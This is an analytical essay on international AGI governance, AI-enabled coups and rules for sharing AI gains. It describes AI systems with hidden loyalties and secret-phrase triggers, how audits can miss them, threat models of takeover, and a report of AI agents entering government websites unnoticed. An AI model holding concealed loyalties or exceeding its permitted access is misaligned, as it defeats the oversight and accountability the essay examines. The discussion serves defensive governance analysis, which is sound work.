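The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because chipmaking depends on their companies. Other governments and very large companies could buy in later. Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ computing operations unless the project approved it and could check that the model would not help automate AI research. Countries outside the project that accepted the limit would receive benefits, while the rest would lose access to trade in AI.

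Votes would follow ownership:

| Holder | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders | 15% together | Yes |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only |
| Countries that accept the limits | 10% | Not clearly settled |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The major decisions include which company builds the AI, limits on what its designers may align it to, when to deploy a model or release its weights, and any change to the treaty.

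The two-thirds rule might not be enough to stop the United States from making major decisions alone. If companies bought the whole 23%, and neither their shares nor the 10% carried votes, the American 52% would be about 78% of the remaining voting shares. Forethought's summary gives the United States 52% of the votes, which would avoid the problem, but a treaty would have to say how to count shares that can't vote. If every share did vote, the nine founders together would have 67%, barely enough to pass a major decision without anyone else.

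This makes the founders' own two-thirds condition very important, but the draft treaty leaves it out. With the condition, the United States needs at least five other founders to make a major decision, and any four founders can block one. Without it, the outcome depends on who buys the 23%. If China bought all of it, China and the United States would together have 75% and could rewrite the treaty against the wishes of every other member.

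China could join, but not as a founder, because Forethought presumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one. Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips, would also be left out of the founding group to make it easier for China to take part. Forethought admits that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get meaningful international control.

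The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. As with Comsat, the companies developing the AI would know far more than the governors. The list of major decisions doesn't include the timing of training runs, or using a model inside the project to speed up its own research, unless that counts as deployment. Those could be the most important decisions of all during an intelligence explosion, and the United States, with its simple majority, might control them. Hastings-Woodhouse's board, by comparison, would have to approve internal use separately.

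Forethought also wants physical checks in case the United States defects. Half the data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights, divide them among the founders, and require two thirds of the founders to agree before anyone could unlock them. These checks work best before the project has finished a powerful model. Chips need the decrypted weights to run a model, so a country that took over a data centre while the model was running might get a copy, unless the chips kept the weights hidden. Soldiers could also disconnect any kill switch they found.

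Members would have to replace the treaty with a definitive one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But amendments count as major decisions, so the United States could probably keep its 52% majority by rejecting any change to it. The United States gave up its majority in an international body in 1973, but that body could not threaten anyone, and nobody knows whether it would do the same in one that could.

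Forethought expects many specifics of the proposal to be wrong. Its main hesitations are that nobody has governed anything quite like this, that bureaucracy could lead to worse decisions, and that power could become too concentrated. It is more confident that somebody should work out a good version in advance, because a sudden crisis could make governments willing to create such a project in a hurry.

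### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter jet programme, in which the United States leads, a private contractor does most of the work, and allies pay part of the cost in return for contracts and early access. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

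| | Forethought's project | Belfield's partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Can join later, but not as a founder | A likely member from the start |
| China | Free to join later | Outside, with possible agreements once the project is running |
| Who decides | The United States on most matters, with wider agreement on major ones | The United States, after informing or consulting the others |
| Data centres | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Probably all in the United States |
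| What allies can do if they object | Vote, withhold their part of the weights, or use a kill switch | Complain or leave |

Belfield considers decisions by unanimity, by one vote per country, and by votes weighted partly by financial contribution, as at the International Monetary Fund. All three risk gridlock or the United States being outvoted, so he expects the United States to insist on deciding alone. Its allies would still have some influence, because they could withdraw people, money, energy and chipmaking equipment. They might also threaten to start a project without the United States, though he doubts that East Asian countries that rely on American protection would take that risk.

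A member country's threat to leave is strong only while the project needs something from it. In the first year, a Dutch refusal to supply chipmaking machines could do serious damage. Once the project has enough chips, or AI that can design and build replacements for the machines, the Netherlands could leave with little effect. Treaty voting rights have the same weakness if nobody can enforce them, but they at least give officials inside the leading country a legal reason to refuse an order that breaks the treaty.

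Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven properties. The allied partnership comes first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. He says the rankings are his own judgements. The one on misuse is hard to reconcile with his design, because it relies partly on the partnership having several decision-makers, and the version he considers likely has only one. His argument about secrecy is better. A project that needed money from ten governments could not be as secret as the Manhattan Project, because its leaders would have to explain it to all of them, and a president would find it hard to plan a surprise attack without an ally learning of it.

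### Deadlock, bad members, spies and capture

Deadlock is the objection that treaty designers have thought about most. Intelsat lowered its voting threshold when members could not agree within 60 days. That suits budgets, but it would be dangerous for releasing an AI model, because members in favour would only have to wait for the lower threshold. It would be better to set the threshold according to what happens if members don't agree. A high threshold is reasonable for starting a training run, since deadlock only delays it, but a small group should be able to stop a dangerous model that would otherwise keep running. In the five-country example, the project could require 75 votes to deploy a model but only 25 to switch it off, so that C and E could switch it off together. Members might use that power to extract money or favours, but the project could limit this by making a shutdown temporary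 unless a majority confirms it.

Baruch worried that a violator could act faster than a council could debate its punishment. In Forethought's draft, enforcing the treaty counts as a major decision, so the United States could block any penalty against itself. Baruch wanted to abolish this kind of veto. The draft's kill switches and divided weights would have to compensate for it.

Another objection is that a member could be, or become, authoritarian. A project under the United Nations would include dictatorships from the beginning. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies. It argues that few democratic leaders want to rule as dictators, so the typical leader in the coalition is much less likely to want this than one leader chosen at random. That helps with major decisions, which require six founders to agree, but not with ordinary ones, where a single member has 52% of the vote. Excluding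 China would also leave a rival with strong reasons to race, spy or threaten, which Forethought acknowledges as a drawback of its plan. The promised benefits are meant to reduce this danger.

A multilateral project would give spies more ways in. One reader who commented on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought that keeping the technology from spreading would be hard, if not impossible, and that this alone could make such a project undesirable. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project, was a German-born British citizen. Belfield takes the worry seriously, but replies that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies, and that American security agencies could guard the partnership's computers on American soil.

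But an arrangement that protects the AI from foreign spies can leave it open to seizure by its host. If every data centre is in the United States under American guard, thieves face a single well-defended target, but the allies can't stop a president who decides to keep the AI. Spreading the centres among the allies gives them data centres they could withhold, but leaves more buildings and people to watch. It also brings back Baruch's problem that any host government could seize the plant on its territory.

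Finally, a joint project puts everything in one organisation, so anyone who captures it gets everything. Having many members helps if each can see for itself what is happening. Rost argues that if a superintelligent AI itself had authority, safeguards that normally work separately would weaken together, because holding the AI accountable, contesting its decisions and limiting its scope all depend on people being able to understand what it does. A joint project run mostly by AI could have a similar weakness. If all nine founders relied on the contractor's reports and its AI, they would be as easy to steer as the council in the 80,000 Hours scenario. Each founder would need its own experts with access to the training records, and probably AI systems from another supplier to help read them.

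### The Manchester Compact

The plan governments are discussing at the end of 2026 is much closer to an inspectorate. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four guardrails in the proposed "Manchester Compact". Developers should make AI that does what people want and be able to step in when it goes wrong. They should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

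The Compact is still a proposal. Britain hopes to reach agreement on it in 2027, when it holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government is putting this ahead of a domestic AI law. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, will publish draft standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

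The Compact would mainly let more people see what developers are doing. Britain's announcement mentions no compulsory inspections, penalties or control over chips, so the power to give or refuse orders would stay where it is now. On Belfield's path to an International AI Agency, governments first test models, then link their testing institutes and agree on common safeguards. Monitoring and trial inspections of data centres come later. The Compact would fit at the common safeguards stage. Its inspectors would also have imperfect tools. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

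Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. In a small first step, the two countries agreed in September to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Days later, President Trump dismissed calls to work with China on AI safety, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported. In November, the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technology and supply networks, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). That group could be a starting point for a partnership like Belfield's, but it exists to guard against risks from China, and the Manchester Compact needs China's agreement.

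## How to check whether a small group could seize control

Charters, constitutions and treaties restrain a leader only while enough people would refuse to help break them. In a coup, a small group takes power illegally. A military coup is usually abrupt, while in an executive coup someone already in office removes the checks on their power one by one until nothing can stop them. Both kinds have always needed many people to go along.

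In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how a small part of an army can carry out a coup. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most of them try to be on the winning side, and a coup succeeds once they believe it already has. A tenth of an army can be enough if the other nine tenths, who may prefer the old government, each think everyone else has changed sides. Even then, the new rulers need the rest of society to cooperate. After one coup in Ghana, discontent spread so widely that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

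Executive coups are slower than military ones, and it is often hard to say when one happened. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters, who want a justification they can believe, or at least repeat in public. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Davidson considers mature democracies robust against military coups but much less so against executive ones.

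### How AI could replace the helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three developments that would make it easier for a few people to seize power.

A small group could seize control by using an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect one another to be, so a president who wanted to stay in power illegally could count on little help from them. Davidson points out that under current law it might be legal to program military robots to follow the president's instructions. AI workers in a tax office, a police force or a company could also be made loyal to one leader.

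Even AI workers that refuse most unlawful orders could be a weaker safeguard than the people they replace, because they think alike. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials, each of whom would comply 70% of the time, independently. All ten comply in about 3% of cases. If ten copies of an AI that would accept only 5% of such orders replace them, the order succeeds about 5% of the time, because when one copy accepts, the others almost certainly do too. Real officials influence one another, as Singh's account of coups implies, so the true figure for them would be higher than 3%. The example is still a reason to buy AI for sensitive work from more than one supplier.

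The second development is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users or the public but secretly favours one person or group. Someone without any office might gain this loyalty by influencing the training of a widely used model, and if that model helps to train its successors, they could inherit it. Davidson thinks a plot could succeed with secret control of about 10% of an automated force, provided the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

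The third is exclusive access to the strongest AI, which could help a small group seize control even if no system is disloyal. An executive coup is usually a long contest between a leader and the courts, legislators and journalists who resist. A leader with much better AI than those opponents would plan better and react faster. Exclusive access also makes hidden loyalties harder to find, since outsiders can't examine a system they aren't allowed to use.

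### Would the engineers become the new guard?

Gunitsky (2026, *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*) doubts that a ruler can escape dependence on other people by replacing subordinates with AI. Dictators have always had to choose between capable subordinates, who might overthrow them, and loyal but mediocre ones, who govern badly. AI seems to offer both loyalty and competence, and some governments are interested. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials. The prime minister of the United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years.

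But engineers have to maintain and retrain these systems, and the ruler can't judge whether they are doing it honestly. They would also choose which warnings reach him. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who began by protecting emperors and ended up selling the throne. Russia's government already makes concessions to such people, offering computer specialists deferments from conscription and subsidised mortgages when they began leaving in 2022.

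Many autocracies would also depend on foreigners, because they can't build frontier AI themselves. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A ruler whose police relied on those models would have lost access to them during the shutdown.

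The objection is a good argument against the idea that a single person could soon rule alone, but a ruler and thirty engineers would still be a very small controlling group. The engineers could also lose their leverage as AI takes over the maintenance. Gunitsky doesn't expect that in the foreseeable future, but spoke to one prominent researcher who thought it would happen soon.

Officials may be able to resist automation while the state still needs them. A Chinese system that compared more than 150 government databases flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The bureaucrats it monitored objected, and local governments began rolling it back in 2019. Replacing half a civil service would also give the remaining half a reason to resist, at least until machines could do their jobs too.

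### How likely is it?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay from Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that both assumptions hold would get about 9% (0.40 × 0.23), plus the risk of small-group rule if either assumption fails.

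Most of the 23% comes from routes that involve heads of government. In the most likely routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI, or a democratic leader joins forces with one of the top AI companies. Routes that involve company leaders alone add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could still stop it. By subtraction, all other routes account for less than four percentage points.

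A small group could also gain control without a coup. If an autocracy wins the race, its existing rulers may keep their power and extend it over a much larger territory. Safeguards against coups in Washington would not prevent this, and might slow the American project down.

The numbers are informed guesses. They combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges around the results are wide. Ranges in such models are wide because small differences in the inputs compound. Suppose a plot needs five things to happen, and each has a 60% chance given that the earlier ones happened. The plot then succeeds about 8% of the time. At 50% each, it succeeds 3% of the time, and at 70% each, 17%. Nobody can tell 60% from 70% on questions like these, so the ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than any of the percentages.

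The reasons behind the estimates suggest when to revise them. The estimate for company leaders should rise if companies keep their best models to themselves or if the government's defences come to depend on one company's AI. An alliance between a president and one company looks less dangerous if several companies remain about equally advanced, since Congress and the courts could turn to the others, and more dangerous if the companies merge. The estimate for autocracies depends heavily on whether the democracies keep their lead and stop others from stealing their model weights. A faster intelligence explosion would give everyone less time to react to a seizure of power by any of these routes.

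### Checks for each kind of controller

One practical way to start is to count the people who would have to knowingly carry out a clearly unlawful order, such as cancelling an election, for it to work. A second count leaves out every job that AI is due to take over in the next two years. If the first count is 5,000 and the second is 12, the next step is to find out who can retrain the AI that will do the other 4,988 jobs, and who would notice if they did. In selectorate theory, the second count is an early estimate of how small the winning coalition could become.

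| Controller | What to check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Who can change what the models are trained to do, and who sees the record of it | Executives use versions of the model whose activity nobody logs |
| A government | Whether the AI used by soldiers, police and officials answers to the law or to the leader | AI takes over the jobs of officials who have refused orders |
| An international body | How quickly members could respond if the host country or the contractor took the AI | The host keeps postponing inspections |
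| A company and a government together | Whether either would still report the other's misconduct | The company gets favours its rivals don't, while its AI spreads through the security services |

Many warning signs at a company have innocent explanations. A long delay between finishing a model and selling it, for example, may mean that the company is testing it carefully. It's therefore better to ask whether anybody outside the company has used the internal model and was free to report what they found. It would be harder to find an innocent explanation for cutting the safety team off from the training records. Cotra's remedy for exclusive access is to sell any model the company uses internally, and the remedy for private loyalty is to train models to obey the law.

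When checking a government, the trend matters more than any single step, because each step in an executive coup may be legal and have a plausible excuse. Firing one nuclear regulator, for example, proves little. An observer could list the bodies able to reverse the leader's decisions, such as the courts, the legislature, the inspectors and the armed forces, and cross each one off when the leader gains control over it. Automating the armed forces should count for more than automating the tax office, because courts and legislators have no troops and depend on soldiers and police who would refuse to enforce an illegal order against them.

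For an international body, the main comparison is between how soon a country could use what it seized and how soon the other members' response would hurt it. Baruch expected that a country that seized an atomic plant would still need months to make a bomb, but one that seized a running AI data centre might be able to use the AI the same day. If the members' strongest response is to stop selling chips to the host, and the host already has enough chips for three years, the threat will not deter it much. Emergency rules deserve particular attention because they often let the host or the contractor act without the board. An emergency power with no expiry date is a bad sign, and so is a member withdrawing its technical experts to save money.

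An alliance between a company and a head of government is easy to miss because each is supposed to check the other. The White House accord of September 2026 was an open agreement, and nothing suggests a plot, but Görgen describes it as turning the companies' self-regulation into state policy, with the president's signature beside those of the executives. When a government signs the same promise as the companies it regulates, it helps to know who else would object if both sides broke it.

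### Losing control without a coup

A small group could also gain control without seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments, economies and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people to take part. A state that lives on taxes on wages needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and willing to work, but if it lives on taxes from AI companies instead, it can neglect its citizens. The companies can use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might have restrained them.

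In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a version in which elections continue and the candidate who promises the most generous handouts wins. Voters are content because they are getting rich. Behind the scenes, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence what everyone else believes.

The checks above would miss much of this, because no one gives an unlawful order. It would show up in measures that change more slowly, such as the share of government revenue that comes from people's work, or how often a policy changes after most voters turn against it. The second is probably the better test. Norway collects a lot of money from oil and has remained a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil.

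### Rules that tell AI to refuse

If AI is going to do the work of people who might have refused to help seize power, one defence is to train it to refuse too. Anthropic's constitution, which the company has used to train Claude since January 2026, lists a few things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. In less extreme cases, Claude should judge whether someone is gaining power by fair means, whether they are doing so openly, and whether courts, elections and the press can still hold them to account. The constitution compares Claude to the "many hands" that seizures of power used to need, and says Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate ones even if Anthropic asks.

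The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, has addressed the subject by naming particular harms. The 2025 edition ruled out using the models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic processes, and it said that humanity should control how AI is used. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, including human agency.

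Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, so a specialised model built for an army could follow different rules. Training may also fail to make a model follow a written rule.

A deeper problem is that these documents tell AI to refuse to help with a seizure of power, but not to stop one. Under Anthropic's constitution, if Claude has strong evidence that someone has hijacked the company's normal chain of authority, it should stop helping and become passive. It should not lie, sabotage anyone's work or resist being shut down. The 2025 Model Spec similarly told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality. This is sensible while nobody can be sure that an AI's judgement is right, because a system willing to fight leaders it considers illegitimate might overthrow an elected one by mistake. But passive AI stops a plot only if the plotters need its help. In Davidson's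 example, the disloyal 10% win because the other 90% do nothing. A government that automates its forces should therefore keep enough human soldiers and police to act when the AI does nothing. It could also have the AI report the suspicious orders it refuses to a court or a legislative committee.

### AI that follows the law

*Law-Following AI* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people they work for order them to break those laws. The aim is to prevent the use of "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their employers and willing to break the law for them. Under the proposal, only law-following agents could do important government work. One advantage of this standard is that it is public. A soldier already has a duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, and a court can decide afterwards whether it was unlawful.

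The law is least clear in the situations where this defence matters most. During a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is, and an AI that waits for them to settle it stays passive, which is what a plotter would want. The leaders of an executive coup may also change the law before giving their orders. Anthropic's constitution addresses this by saying that Claude should value checks on power even when the law does not require them. This covers more cases, but it relies more on the judgement of the AI and the company that trained it.

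A partial safeguard would be for government AI to refuse to act on a new rule that weakens elections or courts until a set period has passed and a large majority of legislators has confirmed it. Many constitutions similarly require a larger majority for amendments than for ordinary laws. A leader with overwhelming support in the legislature could still make such changes, but more slowly.

### Audits and wider access

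An auditor looking for a hidden loyalty in an AI model needs much more access than a customer has. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only question the model from outside, and it failed.

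This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find. In a real audit, finding nothing is hard to interpret. If a hidden loyalty showed itself in one out of every 10,000 realistic situations, testing 10,000 of them would have about a 63% chance of catching it, and reaching 95% would take roughly 30,000. Testing would almost never reveal a loyalty triggered by a secret phrase, so auditors would also need the training records. Companies may not know what their systems are doing even when nobody is hiding anything. According to Görgen, OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, an intrusion the company had not noticed.

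Giving several branches of government access to the strongest AI would address a different danger. If Congress and the courts could use models as good as the president's, they could check the president's legal arguments, read thousands of pages of official records and prepare a response as fast as the executive branch does. They would need their own computing budget and staff, since a judge with one account on a system controlled by the White House would gain little. Using systems from different suppliers would be safer, in case one system had a hidden loyalty.

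Wider access also has risks, because each additional user gives spies another opening, and some models may be too dangerous to hand to hundreds of legislative staff. But a small, security-cleared technical office that works only for the legislature would take away much of the advantage of exclusive access. The office has to exist before a crisis, because a president who is trying to remove checks on presidential power is unlikely to sign a budget that creates it.

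### Who writes the rules?

All these defences depend on rules, and the most obvious people to write them are the ones they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic wrote its constitution and can revise it. The Pentagon has already tried to make the company drop some of its limits on military use. A government could go further and require every supplier to train its models to treat the head of state's orders as lawful. The AI would then be following the law when it obeyed those orders, and its developers would state this in their published rules.

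Rules for a dominant AI protect better against a takeover when changing them takes time and other people have to know about it. If a company publishes its rules and lets outsiders check the trained model against them, a leader who wants a secret exception has to order a new training run, involve the staff who carry it out, and hope that no inspector compares the result with the published rules. Writing the rules early also helps, because a party that doesn't know whether it will win the next election has good reason to want AI that would refuse to cancel that election.

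Rules against seizing power are therefore most useful when the person they bind cannot change them alone. For any such rule in a company's or country's constitution, an assessor should find out who would have to approve deleting it and how many days would pass before the public found out.

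## Choosing a rule for sharing the gains

A company with far better AI than anyone else could become extremely rich without seizing anything. AI companies often promise that everyone will benefit. Checking that promise requires a rule that defines what counts as a gain, when sharing starts, how much the owners give up, who receives it, and whether the recipients get votes as well as money.

A rule that shares only profits would miss many gains, such as those customers get from low prices. Suppose an AI company can give a customer legal advice worth $100 at a cost of $5. If it has no competitors and charges $90, it makes $85 and the customer gains $10. A rule that takes 20% of profits collects $17. If competition pushes the price down to $10, the customer gains $90 and the company makes $5, so the same rule collects only $1, even though the public is better off. But low prices help only people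 with money to spend, and many people might have little if machines did most of the work.

A company's profit can also stay low while its value rises sharply. A company with $3 trillion in sales that spends $2.9 trillion on research and rented computers makes only $100 billion in profit, but investors may value it at many trillions because its research could bring in more money later. A rule based on profit would collect little until the company slowed its spending. A rule based on shares would give recipients something right away, but the value of those shares would depend on investors' guesses about the future.

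Sharing can start immediately or only after the company passes some threshold. Owners can agree to a high threshold more easily, because they give up nothing unless they become far richer than they expect. But a company that stays just below the threshold shares nothing. The money can go to one country's citizens, to everyone alive, or to causes the donor prefers, and foreigners are the easiest people to leave out. Recipients without votes have no say if the payer changes its mind, like the people in the earlier example whose income depended on five founders.

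### The common good principle and the Windfall Clause

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He thought commercial companies could accept it. A company might promise to share any profits above some very high level, say a trillion dollars a year, with everyone in the world, while profits below that level would go to its shareholders. Since hardly any company expects to earn so much, making the promise in advance costs almost nothing.

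Companies also have a selfish reason to agree early to share the gains. Suppose ten companies each have a one in ten chance of winning a market worth $10 trillion. Each can expect $1 trillion on average, but a company's owners would benefit far more from the first trillion than from the tenth, so a guaranteed $1 trillion is much better for them than a 10% chance of $10 trillion. All ten companies should prefer to agree before they know who will win, and the winner will no longer have this reason to share afterwards.

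The principle alone is too vague to check. A company that sold a useful product worldwide at a very high price could argue that it was already benefiting all humanity. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes a more definite promise. A company would sign a contract with a "distributor", an organisation that receives the money and passes it on. The company's payments would depend on its pre-tax profits as a share of world output.

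| Part of the year's profits, measured against world output | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| The first 0.1% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. The results below assume a world economy of $100 trillion, somewhat smaller than today's, and eight billion people.

| Profits | Payment, as a share of world output | Payment | Share of profits | Per person on Earth |
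|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% ($500 billion) | 1% of 0.4% = 0.004% | $4 billion | 0.8% | $0.50 |
| 5% ($5 trillion) | 0.009% + 20% of 4% = 0.809% | $809 billion | 16% | about $100 |
| 20% ($20 trillion) | 0.009% + 20% of 9% + 50% of 10% = 6.809% | $6.8 trillion | 34% | about $850 |

The brackets are only an illustration, but they are designed so that a company always keeps part of every extra dollar. If it instead owed 20% of all its profits as soon as they passed 1% of world output, a rise from $999 billion to $1,001 billion would cost it about $200 billion, and it would have a strong motive to stay small or hide money. The small payments below 1% also let the distributor practice while little is at stake.

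Measuring profits against world output also keeps the rule from becoming outdated. O'Keefe and colleagues use a forecast of $268 trillion in world output in 2060, in 2010 dollars. A company with $5 trillion in profits would then owe $488 billion, compared with $809 billion in the smaller economy above. Bostrom's fixed threshold of a trillion dollars would fall from 1% of world output in the smaller economy to less than 0.4% in the larger one.

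In 2020 only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, had large enough profits to owe anything. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached 1% of world output, the level at which they start to call profits a windfall.

That is partly why they think American company law allows directors to sign. The promise will probably never cost much, and it could bring goodwill, better relations with governments and easier recruitment. One study they cite found that firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility pay 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. But the argument gets weaker as a windfall becomes more likely. If a company has a one in 1,000 chance of owing $809 billion in some future year, the promise's expected cost for that year is about $0.8 billion. At one in ten it is $81 billion, and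 shareholders would want to know what the company gains in return. The best time to ask a company to sign is therefore while a windfall still seems very unlikely, and that time may have passed for the leading AI companies.

Another objection is that a company that signs might fall behind one that doesn't. If each makes $5 trillion in profits, the signer keeps about $4.2 trillion and its rival keeps all $5 trillion, which leaves the rival more to spend on chips and research. O'Keefe and colleagues list competitiveness among their design requirements, and the low rates on profits below 1% of world output protect a company while it is growing. Those rates don't help in a race between two giants, so the clause works best if all the leading companies sign it or a government turns it into a tax.

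Companies might also reduce their reported profits. O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of subsidiaries and affiliates together, which stops a company from moving money to a sister firm that never signed. But a company could still spend $2.9 trillion on research, as in the earlier example, and that spending might be what makes it dominant.

The payments may also be too small. Workers now earn roughly half of world output, which would be $50 trillion in the example. If AI took over nearly all paid work, $6.8 trillion would replace about a seventh of that income. World output would presumably have grown by then, and governments would still collect taxes. But the clause alone would not support a world without jobs, and O'Keefe and colleagues say other solutions would be necessary too. The clause would also leave every decision about the AI with the company's leaders, because the distributor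 would get money but no votes.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026 Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new entity, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. According to the company's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might, for example, make large donations to traditional nonprofits or direct payments to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out because of AI. The board may add another 2% of the company's shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic didn't disclose at the time.

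The phrase "every 50%" can mean two things. If each step is 50% above the previous one, the company reaches the first three when its value is 1.5, 2.25 and about 3.4 times the baseline. If each step adds 50% of the baseline, it reaches them at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline.

| Value compared with the baseline | Fund's share if steps compound | Fund's share if counted from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
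| 1.5 times | 7% | 7% |
| 2 times | 7% | 9% |
| 5 times | 11% | 21% |
| 10 times | 15% | 41% |

If each step is a 50% rise over the previous one, a tenfold rise contains five steps, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. If each step is 50% of the baseline, it contains 18, because a tenfold rise is an increase of 900%. If a company worth $1.5 trillion grew to $15 trillion, the fund would own about $2.3 trillion on the first reading and $6.2 trillion on the second. Both figures are upper limits because the board may decline any step. If it declined them all, the fund would have 5%, or $750 billion.

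Counting from the baseline would also mean that each step took 2% of the company from the other shareholders, while the growth needed to reach the next step shrank relative to the company's value. Once the company was worth about 12.5 times the baseline, each further step would take more from them than they gained from the growth. At about 25 times the baseline, the fund would own everything. No board would agree to that, so either the steps compound or the board expects to stop granting them long before then.

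More details came out when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, reports that the fund received 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November. She also cites a TechCrunch report that the baseline is $83, the price at which Anthropic first sold shares to the public. If so, the first step comes at $124.50 on either reading. The second comes at $166 if Anthropic counts each step from the baseline and at $186.75 if the steps compound, so outsiders may not learn which reading is right until the price has doubled.

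The fund's share is also a little less than 5%, because that figure is based on the number of shares on 30 June, before Anthropic sold new ones. At $83 a share, the company's valuation of about $1.5 trillion implies roughly 18 billion shares, which would make the fund's share about 4.7%. Unless Anthropic tops it up, that percentage will keep shrinking as the company issues more shares to investors and employees.

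Anthropic still hasn't said who will run the fund or when it will begin to pay out. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns completely, and such companies have to disclose less than charitable foundations do. An American private foundation generally has to give away about 5% of its assets each year, which would be $3.7 billion for a fund of this size, but Anthropic's fund has no such duty. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), the accounting professor Brian Mittendorf worries that payments outside conventional charity could make the public benefit harder to assess. Anthropic replies that it wants to be able to switch between different kinds of giving, which is a fair reason to avoid a foundation but doesn't justify keeping the fund's governance undisclosed.

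The fund gives the public no say in the company because it holds Class N shares, which have no votes (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*). According to Anthropic's prospectus, these shares generally become voting shares when they pass to an unaffiliated buyer or recipient. A charity that received shares directly might get votes, but the founders would still hold their majority.

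Anthropic says the fund and pledges by its founders and employees together commit roughly 20% of its shares to the public good (ABC News, *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*, 2026). Canelakes' figures allow a rough check. Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company's matching donations would add about $53 billion, both at $95 a share. The founders have promised 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at $83 a share. Converted into shares and added to the fund, these commitments come to about 18% of the company.

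The founders' promise is the largest of these and the least certain, because the prospectus describes it as voluntary and revocable. The founders and employees can each choose which causes receive their money, and someone who loses a job to Claude has no claim on any of it.

### The Sanders bill

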